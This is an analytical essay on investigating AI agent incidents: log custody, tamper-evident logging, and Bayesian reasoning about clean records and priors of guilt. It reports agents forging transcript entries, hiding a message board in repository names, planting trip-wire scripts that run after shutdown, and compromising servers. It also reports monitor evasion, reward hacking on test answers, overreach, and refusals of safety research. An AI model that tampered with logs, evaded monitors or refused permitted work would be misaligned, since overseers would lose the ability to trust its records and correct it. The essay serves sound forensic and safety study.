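Custody should also cover the tools used to analyze the evidence. Losey recommends keeping the AI model, its configuration and the data it reviewed, as well as the conclusions people drew from its analysis. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack data, so it ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines. Because the analysis ran locally, it sent no stolen credentials outside the company. Another investigator with the same logs could also run the same model and see whether it reaches the same conclusions. That may be impossible with a commercial model if its developer has since updated or withdrawn it.

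### Preparing the record before anything goes wrong

Most of these problems are much easier to fix before an incident than after one. Forensic readiness means setting up a system in advance so that it produces usable evidence. Ezell and colleagues propose a basic version in which developers and operators keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request.

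Dehghantanha and Homayoun divide an investigation into four phases (collection, preservation, analysis and reporting) and three levels of access to the AI system. An investigator with access to the model's internals should hash and sign the model and its training data. One with access only to the deployed system should copy its logs and document stores and freeze its settings. One who sees only inputs and outputs can do little more than save them with their times and the model's stated version. They also advise collecting the most short-lived evidence first, such as the text in the model's context when it acted.

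The grid is a sensible checklist. Two of the gaps it identifies, custody across organisations and the lack of a standard way for a model's provider to hand over evidence, were serious problems in July. But Hugging Face doesn't fit neatly into any of the three levels, because it knew nothing about the model yet had thousands of the agents' logged actions. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that their levels are idealised. Their only worked example is the fictional financial firm, so there is no evidence yet that investigators who use the grid reach the right answer more often.

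HANSARD is more ambitious because it starts from the assumption that the suspects produce the record. Sardianos and colleagues distinguish three classes of adversary:

- A1 is an outside attacker who manipulates agents through what they read, but doesn't touch the logging.
- A2 is an agent that expects an investigation and acts to mislead it.
- A3 is a recorder that colludes, and can omit, reorder or invent entries.

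A guilty payment agent with write access to the logs could be both A2 and A3.

The design places recording software, called witnesses, at five points: when an agent calls its model, uses a tool, messages another agent, writes to memory or delegates work. Each witness numbers its entries, links them in a hash chain and continuously publishes hashes that commit it to the log so far. If the numbers run 41, 42, 44, an entry is missing. This offers more protection than an ordinary hash chain, but only for channels that have a witness. The agents hid the July message board in the directory names of a software repository. A witness on tool use might have recorded the messages as repository requests, but someone would still have had to recognise them as conversation. The agents also replaced part of the system that ran their commands, so a witness in the wrong place would have preserved a record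 of commands that never ran.

HANSARD also tackles what its designers call attribution laundering, where a harmful act is spread over interchangeable agents so that removing any one of them would not have prevented it. Investigators replay the incident with some agents suppressed. Let v(S) be the probability that suppressing the agents in group S prevents the harm. The design then computes

ρ = (v(all agents) − the sum of v for each agent alone) / v(all agents)

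Suppose the payment agent and the second model were both ready to send the shutdown command, and each would have sent it if the other had not. Only suppressing both would prevent the shutdown, so ρ = (1 − 0)/1 = 1. A value near 1 means that the harm came from the combination and no single agent was decisive. Suppose instead that one had to obtain a credential before the other could use it. Suppressing either one alone would then prevent the shutdown, so ρ = (1 − 2)/1 = −1.

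This does not excuse the agent that sent the command. Investigators can suppress the first agent again while keeping the second model inactive, as it was in the actual events. The shutdown no longer happens, so the first agent counts as a cause. This is a good answer to the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway. But Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that a system with innocent backup agents would also get a high ρ. The method also requires a faithful replay, and they say that investigators should not claim to have established a cause where that is impossible.

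They grade findings in four tiers. A story pieced together from the logs is E0, which can suggest hypotheses but does not count as evidence. A sealed and complete record from one witness is E1, which can support only a description of what that witness recorded. Adding successful replays gives E2, which can support a claim about cause. Naming a responsible person or organisation requires E3, where independent witnesses under separate control agree. E3 turns the rule about independent records into a standard, and would protect the administrator in the payment case from being blamed on the basis of a single log.

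However, the tiers are too rigid to be a general test of what investigators may believe, and make more sense as a standard for building systems. If nobody set up sealed recording beforehand, every later finding stays at E0, no matter how good the investigation is. The July attack appears to be such a case, yet the matches between the two companies and the agents' own transcripts leave little doubt about who did it.

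Sardianos and colleagues describe HANSARD as "an architecture, not a system". They have not measured how often it would blame the wrong party, and they say it is an open question whether a busy system could handle the overhead. But the hash chains it uses are old and well understood. The payment operator could already send the latest hash of its command log to another company every minute, and keep a copy of the log under an account that neither the agent nor the two administrators can use. A command that never reached the log would still be missing, but nobody could rewrite the 02:14 entry at 02:20 without creating a mismatch with the hashes already sent.

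## Whether missing evidence can clear the suspect

Suppose the hashes held at the other company match, so nobody has rewritten the payment operator's log since 02:14. Suppose also that the log contains no shutdown command under the agent's credential. Investigators search it for anything else that points to the agent, such as preparations earlier that night, and find nothing. How much this result should count depends on how good the search was and how well the agent could hide its traces. The agent's defenders will say that the result clears it, and its accusers will say that a capable agent would have left nothing to find.

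### What a clean record is worth

A record is clean if investigators searched it for traces of the suspect's guilt and found none. Let d be the probability that the search would find such traces if the agent were guilty and had hidden nothing. Let c be the probability that a guilty agent tries to hide its traces and succeeds.

The search exposes a guilty agent only if the agent fails to hide its traces and the investigators then find them, which has probability d(1 − c). Otherwise, the record is clean. If we assume that an innocent agent always leaves a clean record, the likelihood ratio of a clean record is

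[1 − d(1 − c)] / 1 = 1 − d(1 − c)

The table uses d = 0.9 and the placeholder prior of 20%.

| Chance that hiding succeeds (c) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of guilt after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 12.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 18.5% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 20% |

A clean record nearly clears an agent that had no way to hide evidence, but it barely matters if the agent would succeed in hiding evidence nine times out of ten. A more careful search doesn't help much in that case, because even a perfect one (d = 1) would only lower the probability of guilt from 18.5% to 18.4%.

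A record that the agent could not reach is much more useful. Suppose the bank's records are also clean, and that they would be clean 40% of the time if the agent were guilty. The combined ratio is 0.91 × 0.4 = 0.364, and the probability of guilt falls to about 8.3%.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two records would miss a guilty agent independently. With these numbers, the assumption matters little. Even if the bank's records missed a guilty agent only when the operator's log did too, the probability of guilt would be 9.1%, because the operator's log added so little. The assumption matters far more when both records are good. If each misses a guilty agent 10% of the time, two clean records lower the probability to about 0.2% if they fail independently, but only to 2.4% if they always fail together. In the bank example, the greater danger is that the 40% is wrong because the agent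 could reach the bank's records after all.

The slogan that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence is therefore wrong as a general rule, though it is often nearly right. Fossils are the usual example. Very few animals become fossils, so the lack of a fossil intermediate between two species is only weak evidence that no such animal lived. Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, explains that the strength of such evidence depends on how likely the cause was to leave the sign. When the sign was unlikely, its absence is still evidence, but very weak. The search with c = 0.9 is one such case, since it had only a 9% chance of exposing a guilty agent.

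Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that scientists who study the distant past rely on absent evidence even when they had little hope of finding any. Brewer thinks they do this because it gives them a framework for investigating related assumptions. In the payment case, investigators who find a clean log should ask whether the agent could write to it and whether it would have captured the command. This is good advice about what to do next, but it does not justify more confidence in the agent's innocence than the formula gives.

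The formula leaves out some information, because investigators rarely find nothing at all. They might find a log entry showing the agent running a routine backup from 02:00 to 02:30. They should then ask how often a guilty agent would leave that entry, not how often it would leave no traces. If a guilty agent would seldom fake a half-hour backup, the entry is stronger evidence of the suspect's innocence than a half hour with no records would be.

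### "It must be very good at hiding"

A clean record can't be a sign of guilt if traces would have been one too. Yet some accusers treat it as one, arguing that the agent must be very good at hiding its traces.

Before the search, the probability of guilt is an average of what it will be after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is:

P(guilty) = P(traces) × P(guilty if traces) + P(clean) × P(guilty if clean)

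With d and c both at 0.9, the chance of finding traces is 0.2 × 0.09 = 1.8%. Finding them would make guilt certain, because we assumed that innocent agents leave none. The other 98.2% of the time, the record is clean and the probability of guilt is 18.5%. The average probability of guilt is 0.018 × 1 + 0.982 × 0.185, which is 20%, the same as the investigators' initial estimate.

If one result would raise the probability above 20%, the other must lower it, because the average has to be 20%. The only exception is a search with no chance of finding anything, which leaves the probability unchanged. This rule is called conservation of expected evidence.

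The accusers' argument is partly true. Suppose a guilty agent is equally likely to hide the evidence perfectly or not at all, and d is still 0.9.

| Hypothesis | Before the search | After a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent | 80% | 87.9% |
| Guilty, and a perfect hider | 10% | 11.0% |
| Guilty, and hides nothing | 10% | 1.1% |

The clean record lowers the total probability of guilt from 20% to about 12%, because it nearly rules out a guilty agent that hides nothing. The probability that the agent is guilty and a perfect hider rises slightly for the same reason. If the agent is guilty, it is now almost certainly a perfect hider.

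People often make this mistake by raising their estimate of c after they see the clean record, which counts the same evidence twice. Investigators should estimate c before the search, based on what the agent could reach and how skilled it is. Even the highest possible value of c only brings the probability of guilt back to 20%.

*The Warped Epistemology of Conspiracy Theories* (American Philosophical Association blog, 2020) describes the same habit in conspiracy theorists, who can save a theory from any refutation by supposing more conspirators, or smarter and more powerful ones. However, each added supposition makes the theory less probable. An agent that could alter the operator's log, the developer's store and the bank's records is a less likely suspect than one that could alter only the operator's log.

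### When nobody left a trace

A similar argument does work. We know someone brought the payment system down deliberately, so one of the five suspects did it. Suppose any of them would normally leave traces in the log, but the log contains none. The agent would hide its traces successfully 90% of the time, and each of the other four would 50% of the time.

The chance of such an empty log is 0.91 if the agent did it and 0.55 if any of the others did. The likelihood ratio is 0.91/0.55, or about 1.65, which raises the probability that the agent is guilty from 20% to 29%.

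This is consistent with the earlier result, because the formula there assumed that the record is always clean if the agent is innocent. That is true of the agent's own traces, but if the agent is innocent then someone else is guilty, and that party's traces would have appeared 45% of the time. Conservation of expected evidence also still holds. Any culprit's traces the search found would usually have belonged to one of the other four, so finding traces would on average have lowered the agent's probability of guilt, to about 5%.

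The argument depends on the claim that the agent hides better than the other suspects, which needs evidence besides the empty log. If all five were equally good at hiding, the empty log would not count against any one of them more than the others. The argument also depends on the shutdown being deliberate. If a malfunction were still possible, an empty log would support that explanation over any suspect's guilt, because a malfunction has no culprit to leave traces.

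A log can also be suspicious because it has too few errors. If honest logs from this system nearly always contain failed commands and small gaps, half an hour without any is some evidence that someone forged the log. But an investigator who argues this has to accept that the usual errors and gaps would have counted in the agent's favour.

### Suspicions that no evidence could refute

A suspicion that survives every clean record may seem unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could refute it. Scientists usually consider this a serious fault in a theory, but Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, thinks it is a much weaker complaint in some cases. He defines a conspiracy theory as an explanation of an event in which a small group acting in secret plays a significant part in causing it. Some of these theories are true, including those about Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair.

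Keeley argues that demanding falsifiability is reasonable only when there is no reason to think that powerful agents are steering the investigation away from the truth. A physicist can demand it because particles don't try to mislead anyone. But Richard Nixon and Oliver North, the White House aide at the centre of Iran-Contra, tried to divert the people investigating them. The Watergate theory was true, so it would have been a mistake to drop it because the White House could explain away each piece of evidence.

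An AI agent that can write to the logs is in a similar position to Nixon, who controlled the White House tapes. A log the agent controls could do little to refute the suspicion against it, and it would be unfair to blame the accuser for that.

But Keeley does not excuse every such theory. He writes that, to his knowledge, conspiracy theories are the only theories whose believers count evidence against them as evidence in their favour. He rejects the bad ones mainly because people who keep believing them must distrust more and more individuals and institutions. He discusses a theory about the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people. According to this theory, a federal law enforcement agency had been watching the plotters, failed to stop them, and let Timothy McVeigh take the blame to hide its incompetence. Keeley finds this not completely implausible, since agencies have covered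 up such failures before. But each time another inquiry finds no cover-up, believers have to conclude that its investigators were also fooled or complicit.

Investigators can apply this test to the payment agent by counting the records it would have had to corrupt. It already had access to the operator's log, but an accuser would have to suppose three break-ins, with no evidence for them, to explain away the clean records at the developer, the bank and the network provider.

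Investigators should count separate systems rather than records, since one administrator password might give access to a dozen logs. Human conspirators, by contrast, have to recruit each new member, and any of them might talk.

It is therefore fair to ask accusers, before anyone checks the records, which record would lower their suspicion. If they name one that the agent could not reach, their suspicion is testable. If no record would lower it, they are no longer relying on evidence. They may still be right, but Keeley is concerned with what people have grounds to believe, which is not always what happened. If an agent hid everything perfectly, investigators would have no grounds for calling it guilty, even though it was.

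### Missing intermediate cases

Wijk and colleagues faced this problem in the Hugging Face inquiry, where all the forged transcript entries they found were small tests. They accepted that sufficiently ambitious tampering might be undetectable from a transcript, but they thought it unlikely to have happened. They reasoned that going from small tests to tampering that erases all evidence of itself is a large step, so attempts at it should have produced some cases in between.

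This is also an argument from missing evidence, and its strength depends on how many agents attempted serious tampering. Suppose each agent that attempts it has a 5% chance of leaving a visible partial success. If n agents try independently, the chance that none of them leaves one is 0.95ⁿ, which is 95% for one agent, 54% for a dozen, and less than 1% for 96. The lack of partial successes is therefore strong evidence about a large group, but almost no evidence about a single agent.

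The Hugging Face agents were numerous, varied in skill, and were not secretive with one another. By the end of 9 July, at least 30 of them had falsified results in their transcripts. When an agent called DAVJUL7 worked out how to replace commands completely, it took about an hour to publish its method on the message board in 21 parts, with safety notes. Failures were also visible in the transcripts, one of which ends about 22 seconds after the agent's first successful forgery, probably because the agent had crashed something. The agents therefore left many partial successes as they learned to forge new entries, and Wijk and colleagues found nothing comparable for rewriting old ones. They also saw no messages on the board announcing that an agent had managed to rewrite old entries, though they did not look thoroughly.

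However, the figure for 96 agents is too optimistic because the agents were not independent. Nearly all were copies of one model, and they used one another's tools, so one good program posted on the board could have taken dozens of them past the intermediate stage together. The effective number may be closer to the dozen or so agents that developed the techniques. For that number the figure is 54%, which makes the argument weak. The 5% is also a guess, and a higher value would make the argument stronger.

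The argument also fails if investigators can't see the intermediate cases. Wijk and colleagues did not know about the forged entries before their third visit to OpenAI. If they had argued then that serious tampering was unlikely because there was no minor tampering, their premise would have been false.

Part of the trouble was that the transcripts were incomplete. OpenAI took about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and could trace only 25% of them to the transcripts available on the second visit. In the later check of 100 random messages, the larger set of transcripts from the third visit contained the exact action behind 93. If there is a 20% chance that an agent did a particular thing, and a search catches every misdeed in the transcripts it covers, a clean result with 25% coverage lowers that chance only to about 16%. With 93% coverage, it falls to under 2%. The real searches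 were less reliable than that, so a clean result from them should lower the chance by less.

The argument from intermediate cases is of little use when the suspect is a single competent agent. The payment agent may have made no clumsy early attempts, or nobody may have noticed them. Even among the Hugging Face agents, at least three seem to have forged results before the first widely copied method appeared, and their techniques did not spread. The payment investigators could widen the sample by asking other companies whether copies of the same model had ever bungled an attempt to alter a log. If nobody had seen this in thousands of deployments, that would be decent evidence that the model does not generally tend to alter logs, but weaker evidence about a copy with unusual access.

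A sudden gain in access also undermines the argument. An agent with an administrator's password may be able to delete an entry with one ordinary command, so there may be no partial successes to find. Access can grow quickly. At about 04:40 on 11 July, an agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. By about 16:00, another was running its own code there, and by early the next morning the agents had compromised much more of the company's infrastructure.

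The argument is therefore reasonable for the period up to 13 July, when agents were still struggling to rewrite old entries. It barely applies to the following week, when they had much greater access at OpenAI, as Wijk and colleagues acknowledge.

### What can exonerate an AI system

The best evidence of an agent's innocence is proof that it could not have done the tampering, because it was not running or had no access. Such proof does not depend on how well the agent hides its traces. But an agent can leave scripts that act after it has stopped running. Some of the Hugging Face agents set "trip-wires", scripts meant to send information about the scorer to the message board after the agents had submitted their work and shut down. Another agent's script posted a message about three and a half hours after the last entry in that agent's transcript.

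A developer's record showing the payment agent idle at 02:14 is therefore not enough to clear it. Investigators also have to look for scripts it left behind and for other agents it might have asked to help. Suppose that after these checks a guilty agent would still appear idle 1% of the time, while an innocent one would appear idle half the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the probability of guilt falls from 20% to about 0.5%.

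Proof that the agent had no access has to cover any access it could have obtained, as well as the access the operator gave it. A list of its permissions would not be enough, since agents have repeatedly found credentials that nobody gave them. Evidence that the payment system accepted shutdown commands only from a terminal with no network connection would be much more convincing.

Strong evidence for another explanation can also clear the agent. Suppose investigators seize the intruder's server and find the shutdown script, saved the day before the outage. Provided the agent could not have planted the script, this find might be 50 times as probable if the intruder was responsible as if any other suspect was. The probability that the agent was responsible then falls to just under 2%. Even if the intruder had tricked the agent into sending the command, the agent would not have acted on its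 own initiative.

Sometimes the alternative explanation is about why the agent acted. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which Gemini 3 Pro broke explicit instructions to use only one tool when that tool was corrupted. This looked like deliberate deception. The behaviour disappeared once the instructions explained what to do if the tool failed, which is good evidence that the model had been unsure how to proceed.

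An innocent explanation that merely fits the facts is much weaker evidence of innocence. The post warns that a competent misaligned model will probably act where it has plausible deniability, so a guilty agent may often have an innocent explanation available. It suggests testing investigators on two models that take the same bad action, one on purpose and one by mistake. In a rough version, both models have to repay a friend. One has a hidden task of sending money to an address that differs from the friend's by one letter. The other repays the friend, and the experimenters then edit its record so that the wrong address appears throughout. A method reliable enough to exonerate a model should clear the second but not the first.

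Clean independent records can also clear an agent, but only if someone has measured how often they would reveal a guilty one. Without that measurement, a clean record is like the failure to catch Kimi K2 Thinking covering up its shortcuts, which the researchers refused to treat as clearing the model. The payment operator could send harmless unauthorised commands and count how many show up in the bank's records. If it sends 20 and all of them show up, the true detection rate could still plausibly be as low as 86%, because at that rate all 20 would show up about 5% of the time. With an 86% detection rate, a clean record would have a likelihood ratio of 0.14 and would lower the probability of guilt from 20% to 3.4%.

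The test commands should also resemble those of an agent trying to avoid notice. Otherwise, the operator learns only how well the record captures a careless agent's actions, and a clean record may be much weaker evidence of innocence than the test suggests.

Several mediocre records can be enough to clear the agent if they are independent. With the operator's clean log and three clean outside records that each miss a guilty agent 40% of the time, the probability that the agent is guilty falls from 20% to about 1.4%. More clean records would lower it further but never to zero, and how low it has to be depends on the decision. The 18.6 percentage points that the agent loses are spread over the other four suspects. Divided equally, they raise each one from 20% to nearly 25%, so investigators should check the administrators against the same records before treating the higher figure as a reason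 to suspect them.

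## Setting the prior probability of guilt

Nearly every probability calculated so far for the payment agent started from a prior of 20%, which was only a placeholder. A rough prior matters little when the evidence is good, but it may determine the verdict when the suspect could have tampered with the evidence.

### Why the starting point matters more here

Suppose three investigators start with different priors and then weigh the same evidence. The table shows how probable each would think the agent's guilt.

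| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Prior of 5% | Prior of 20% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 96% | 99% |
| 6 | 24% | 60% | 86% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 27% | 60% |

With a ratio of 100, all three think the agent is probably guilty, but with a ratio of 1.5, one has almost dismissed the suspicion and another thinks it more likely true than not. The possibility of tampering lowers the ratio, as it did for the trace against the administrator. Finding one record that the agent could not reach often helps more than a long argument about the prior, but investigators can't always find one.

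Fenton, Lagnado and colleagues (2019), in *The Opportunity Prior*, call the difficulty of choosing a prior probability of guilt the "problem of the prior". They note that even strong supporters of Bayesian reasoning in court have often preferred to ignore this problem and discuss only the likelihood ratio. An expert witness can report the ratio and leave the rest to the court, but whoever decides guilt needs both the ratio and the prior to tell whether the evidence meets a standard of proof.

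### Being able to hide it and being likely to do it

The prior should reflect only how likely the agent is to have committed a crime. How well it could hide one affects how much weight a clean record deserves as evidence, through c in the formula for clean records. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Lessons from a Chimp* between capability and propensity, the tendency to attempt something.

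Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities from the claim that severe misalignment Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely. Evidence for one may have no bearing on the other. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, though the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. This exercise helps show how hard the monitors are to evade, but not how often a model would try.

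Mixing the two leads investigators to count capability twice. Suppose they double the prior to 40% because the agent is good at concealment, though they have learned nothing about its tendency to do harm. They then discount its clean log for the same reason, giving it a likelihood ratio of 0.91. They end up at 38% instead of the correct 18.5%.

The prior should account for skill if the act itself required it. If only the agent and the intruder knew enough to write the shutdown commands, the other three suspects drop out, and splitting the prior equally between the remaining two gives the agent 50%. People are also more likely to do something if they expect to get away with it. The same may be true of models, but investigators would need evidence, such as a higher rate of misbehaviour when the model believes nobody is watching. Evaluation awareness makes that rate hard to measure.

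### Equal shares among those with access

The 20% came from dividing suspicion equally among five parties. Fenton and colleagues' opportunity prior is a more careful version of this idea. An earlier version of *The Opportunity Prior* explains how to decide whom to count. Investigators first define an area and period in which the crime certainly took place. They then extend both just far enough to include the closest place and time where they can definitely place the suspect. Everyone inside the extended area and period gets an equal share of suspicion.

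Suppose someone stabbed a shopkeeper between 12:00 and 12:10, and the suspect paid for a coffee two doors away at 12:15. If 40 people, including the suspect, were on that stretch of the street during those 15 minutes, the prior is 1 in 40.

An AI agent can act from any connected machine, so access is the natural substitute for physical distance in setting the prior. Five parties could have sent the shutdown command at 02:14, so the agent's prior probability of guilt is 1 in 5. This method has the advantage of basing the number on facts people can check, such as who held which credentials, rather than on how frightening they find AI.

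The method assumes that a crime took place and that it had only one culprit. Before the investigators of the payment ruled out a malfunction, they might have put the chance of an accident at 50%. The agent's prior probability of guilt would then have been 0.5 × 1/5 = 10%. The method also does not allow for the possibility that the agent and the second model acted together.

The 1 in 5 figure is only the probability that the agent sent the command. To be guilty, the agent must also have acted on its own initiative and known that the shutdown was unwanted. If half of such acts by AI agents turn out to be mistakes or done on somebody's instructions, the prior probability of guilt is 1 in 10, and the probability that the agent sent the command innocently is also 1 in 10.

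The summary of a talk called *Prior Probability and the Presumption of Innocence* traces the equal-shares idea to the statistician Dennis Lindley, among others, and lists several objections. One is that the number of possible culprits varies from case to case, so someone accused of a theft in a lift starts under far more suspicion than someone accused of a theft in a stadium. This inequality is a serious problem in a criminal trial, but it matters little in an inquiry into an outage, where investigators only want the most accurate probability. Another objection is that courts rarely know enough to count the possible culprits reliably. Counting them is even harder for a computer system than for a street, because nobody knows how many people hold a stolen password.

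### Even odds and the presumption of innocence

The American judge Richard Posner proposed a simpler rule in *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence* (1999), under which an unbiased fact-finder starts at even odds so that neither side begins ahead. This can't work for the payment system, because the probabilities for five suspects at 50% each add up to 250%. Starting at even odds is also less neutral than it sounds when there is only one defendant, since it makes the defendant as likely to be the culprit as everyone else in the world combined. Richard Friedman, a law professor, made a similar objection in *A Presumption of Innocence, Not of Even Odds* (2000).

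It seems better to leave the presumption of innocence out of the prior and protect the administrators by requiring a lot of proof before anyone acts against them. As a prior, the presumption would have to be a low number but not zero, because no evidence can raise a prior of zero. But a low prior for one suspect means a higher one for the rest. If investigators presume both administrators innocent and give them 1% each, the remaining 98% falls on the agent, the second model and the intruder, or about 33% each. The administrators have a legal right to the presumption and the agent doesn't, but it would be odd to think the agent more likely to have done it for that reason.

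There is no accepted way to choose between these approaches. In *Evaluating Methods for Setting a Prior Probability of Guilt*, van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues used a simulation to compare a prior based on population, one based on opportunity and one that represents a legal norm. Simulation is a good way to test priors because the researchers know who is guilty. The same test would be worth running with an AI agent among the suspects.

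*In Defence of Subjectivity* (Bozza, Taroni and Aitken, 2026) attributes the worry about missing data to an outdated view of probability. It argues that a probability represents what the decision-maker knows, so they can state one even without data on frequencies. That is right, but two investigators could then start at 1% and 60% without either contradicting themselves. To resolve the disagreement, they will have to look at how often AI agents tamper with evidence, frame others or conceal what they did.

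### Counting past incidents

The prior depends on how often AI agents do such things compared with the other suspects. Suppose, using invented rates, that on any given night the chance of deliberately bringing down the payment system is 1 in 100,000 for each AI model, 1 in a million for each administrator, and 1 in 10,000 for an intruder who is already inside. Once somebody has brought the system down, each suspect's prior is its own rate divided by the sum of all the suspects' rates.

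| Suspect | Chance per million nights | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder | 100 | 82% |
| The AI agent | 10 | 8% |
| The second model | 10 | 8% |
| Each administrator | 1 | 1% |

At these rates, AI agents almost never do this, but that hardly helps the agent's defense, because every other explanation is rare too.

The best public collection of past cases is METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases where an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR gathered them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach (knowingly going beyond the task) and deception. In 5, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript or other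 logs. The collection predates the July attack on Hugging Face, in which agents forged transcript entries.

We can't turn these counts into rates because nobody has published the total number of tasks. Without that total, we can't tell whether forty-four incidents came from ten thousand tasks, which would be alarming, or from ten billion, which would be reassuring.

The counts also depend heavily on who was looking for cases. METR took 18 from its own evaluations, picking the most interesting of over 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and only 3 from an OpenAI blog post. The difference probably reflects how much each company publishes more than how its models behave. The remaining 2 came from companies that shared them anonymously. The Decoder reports that METR has since urged companies to log such incidents systematically. A log would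 be much more useful for setting priors if it also recorded how many times agents had the chance to misbehave and didn't.

Expert judgements of overall risk are another possible source for the prior. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, partly because the model had been deployed for weeks without a major incident. In August, Anthropic raised its own estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR reviewed that assessment in October and, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

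*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) deserves only modest weight. The reviewers describe it as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Even a thorough review would not settle the prior, because "low" describes the chance that a catastrophe will happen at all. The payment investigators already know that an outage happened, and they need to know how likely the agent is to have caused it compared with four other suspects.

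### Ten alarming acts with innocent explanations

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes ten cases to weigh against METR's, in which closer study of an alarming act found a benign explanation. In one, Claude models refused to help with some kinds of safety research, apparently because they thought the requests were attempts to trick them. In another, Gemini 3.1 Pro took undesirable actions because it often saw its environment as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means, or as a simulation without consequences. In a third, Kimi K2 Thinking was asked to improve a prompt for solving mathematics problems and often wrote the test answers into it. It stopped when it had to note after each turn whether it risked doing this, which suggests poor judgement rather than a plan to cheat.

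The post concludes that sceptical priors about misalignment are reasonable, which seems right for a single odd act in a test. But an act with a benign motive is not always a mistake in the sense used here. In one of the ten cases, Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive steps to finish its tasks, using methods the user would not have endorsed, and Anthropic attributed this to overzealousness. If the model knew that the user would object, its behaviour was still misaligned.

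It also matters who supplies the explanation. Three of the ten come from Anthropic's documents about its own models. Developers have an obvious interest in benign explanations, though that doesn't make these three wrong. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted by thezvi, points out that Anthropic told Congress its models' hacking of outsiders was "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked this back.

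Investigators can't use either list to estimate what share of alarming acts are mistakes, because METR included only deliberate acts and the post includes only acts with benign explanations. The figure of one half used above is therefore a guess, and anything from a quarter to three quarters would be defensible.

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute raise a more basic doubt about the evidence that models scheme (covertly and strategically pursue misaligned goals). They compare this evidence with research from the 1960s and 1970s that seemed to show apes learning sign language. Those researchers relied on striking anecdotes until one of them, Herb Terrace, recorded every exchange with his chimpanzee and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

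Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in the AI research. In a well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the TaskRabbit website to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots) and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. One study reported that models "hack" games of chess. Summerfield and colleagues accept this for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games, but the study's definition of hacking also covered unexpected moves, which may just have been bad ones. In many experiments, researchers give a model two conflicting goals and a menacing story, then treat its wavering as a sign of bad intent. A model might waver in the same way if it were told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better, but nobody would find that alarming.

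These are good reasons not to base a prior on laboratory stories. Summerfield and colleagues claim only that the evidence of 2025 could not support strong claims for or against scheming. Some of their complaints don't apply to the July 2026 attack, since nobody scripted it, it hit a real company, and the investigators counted behaviour across about 1,300 transcripts, but the evidence from it still lacks a control group.

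Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay whose authors disclaim any special knowledge of AI, reports "little evidence" in the attack that the agents acted of their own volition. Investigators need to know whether the agents recognised that their acts were unwanted, and there is good evidence that they did. Investigators don't need to establish volition if it means something like consciousness.

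### The incidents nobody caught

Every list of known incidents leaves out the ones that agents hid successfully. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to report or never caught. Training may make incidents harder to detect. Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. If the number of known incidents falls, it could therefore be because agents are behaving better or because they are hiding more of what they do.

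Planted test cases can help developers estimate how many incidents they miss. Suppose a company secretly stages 20 incidents among its agents' ordinary work and its monitors catch 10. If they also catch half of the real incidents, 44 known incidents suggest a total of about 88 (44 divided by 0.5). But with only 20 test cases, catching 10 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%, which gives a total between roughly 60 and 160. METR's 44 incidents also came from several sources with different detection rates, so the 88 only illustrates the method.

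Undetected cases are unlikely to resemble the known ones. Suppose the 5 known incidents that could have fooled a closer look count as careful, and the other 39 as crude. If monitors catch 80% of crude incidents but only 10% of careful ones, the true totals would be about 49 crude incidents and 50 careful ones. Careful deception would then make up about half of all incidents, instead of the 11% found among known cases.

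Planted cases may well be easier to catch than real ones. The people who stage them tend to use tricks that the monitors' builders also know, and a real agent might adapt to the monitor watching it. If the monitors catch half of the planted incidents but only a fifth of the real ones, there would be about 220 incidents behind the 44 known ones, rather than the 88 estimated from the planted cases. Planted cases can also be harder to catch than real ones. METR's researcher at Anthropic planned in notes that the monitors did not cover, whereas a model usually has to plan in a transcript that somebody can read.

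The method can't usefully estimate how often a kind of incident happens if nobody has ever caught one, because zero divided by any detection rate is still zero. If monitors catch only 10% of successful log deletions, ten such deletions have a 35% chance of all going unnoticed.

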